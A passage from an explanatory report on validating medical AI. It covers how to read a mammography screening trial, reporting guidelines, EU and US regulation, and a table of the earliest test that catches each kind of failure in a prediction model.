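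The number of detected cancers is easier to inflate than the number of interval cancers. A screening program can raise it by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are usually found outside the program, for example when a woman notices a lump and sees her doctor. Their number falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next appointment.

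The trial's percentages show the difference between these measures. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Assuming the two groups were the same size, the results per 100 interval cancers in the group without AI were roughly as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 282 | 363 |
| Interval cancers | 100 | 88 |
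| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Screening with AI found 81 more cancers, but there were only 12 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, though treating them earlier may still have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 100, so about two thirds of the improvement does not depend on preventing interval cancers.

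Interval cancers are hard to use as an outcome measure because they are rare and take time to appear. Even with 106,000 women, the trial could not distinguish a 12% reduction from chance, though this does not rule out an effect. A screening program might also value AI for saving time, since interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (2026). For that purpose, it would be enough to know that interval cancers do not become more common.

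### Reporting guidelines and legal duties

Reporting guidelines make trials easier to judge, but they don't require anyone to run one. TRIPOD+AI lists what a study of a prediction model should report, including the source of the data, the definition of the outcome and the treatment of missing values. Wong and colleagues followed it, as did Dutta and colleagues. A study can report all of this and still be badly designed, so reviewers use a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge the risk of bias. Lee and colleagues based their assessment on it, checking things such as each study's patients, inputs, outcome definition and analysis. Another guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers the first live use of a decision-support system. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, it accounts for changes to the product during the rollout and for how people work with it.

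The EU AI Act (2024) sets legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Neither article sets a minimum score or requires a silent trial. A company could therefore report a per-patient AUROC and omit a much lower per-prediction AUROC.

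These two articles did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028 at the latest. Device makers in the EU already need clinical evidence under an older regulation. For high-risk systems in welfare and policing, the original date was August 2026, and the Commission proposed moving it to December 2027 at the latest. Agencies in those fields need to check which date applies to them. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

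American law exempts some decision-support software from medical-device rules if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For AI that counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance that is not itself legally binding. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that manufacturers can also agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes to a model and the methods for testing them. The same paper notes that many health systems leave decisions about validation to individual organizations.

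In the United States, a silent trial typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the review board must determine whether the system is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*.

A 2024 American rule prohibits discrimination through patient care decision support tools. It was still largely in force in 2026, but it does not require hospitals to measure the tools' accuracy. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers monitoring and validation but is voluntary, according to HIT Consultant.

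### The earliest test for each kind of failure

A silent trial can't replace the easier checks that come before it. The health-spending algorithm would have passed one because it predicted spending accurately, and a trial would be a slow way to find a creatinine value in the wrong unit. The table lists the earliest test that can reveal each kind of failure.

| What goes wrong | Earliest test that can reveal it | Stage |
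|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor proxy | Compare it with a more direct measure in a sample of cases | Before training |
| Outcome labels are wrong | Have independent reviewers re-read a random sample | Before training |
| Outcomes exist only for the people selected | Investigate or approve a few of the others at random | Before training |
| Training and test data overlap | Look for duplicates, and split the data by person | Test on past data |
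| Inputs record events after the decision | Rebuild each record as it stood at the time of the decision | Test on past data |
| Inputs reflect a doctor's suspicion | Count only scores from before the first sign of treatment | Test on past data |
| A summary figure hides false alerts or a weak subgroup | Calculate PPV per alert and results for each group | Test on past data |
| A value is impossible or in the wrong unit | Apply schema and range rules | Test of the installed system |
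| A value belongs to another patient | Compare it with earlier results, or repeat the measurement if there are none | Test of the installed system |
| Software fills a gap with a normal value | Trace values back to their source | Test of the installed system |
| Software misreads codes or uses the wrong time period | Enter invented cases with known correct answers | Test of the installed system |
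| Records are out of date | Set an age limit and compare a sample with a newer source | Test of the installed system |
| Records disappear between two systems | Compare the record IDs at both ends | Test of the installed system |
| Live data differ from the training data | Run a silent trial | Silent trial |
| Users follow wrong advice | Give them deliberately wrong advice on written cases | Simulation before launch |
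| Acting on the output changes the outcome | Randomize who can see the output | Randomized trial |
| Conditions change after launch | Repeat the tests on recent cases | Regular use |
| Pressure to improve a measure makes it misleading | Track a second outcome that carries no reward | Regular use |
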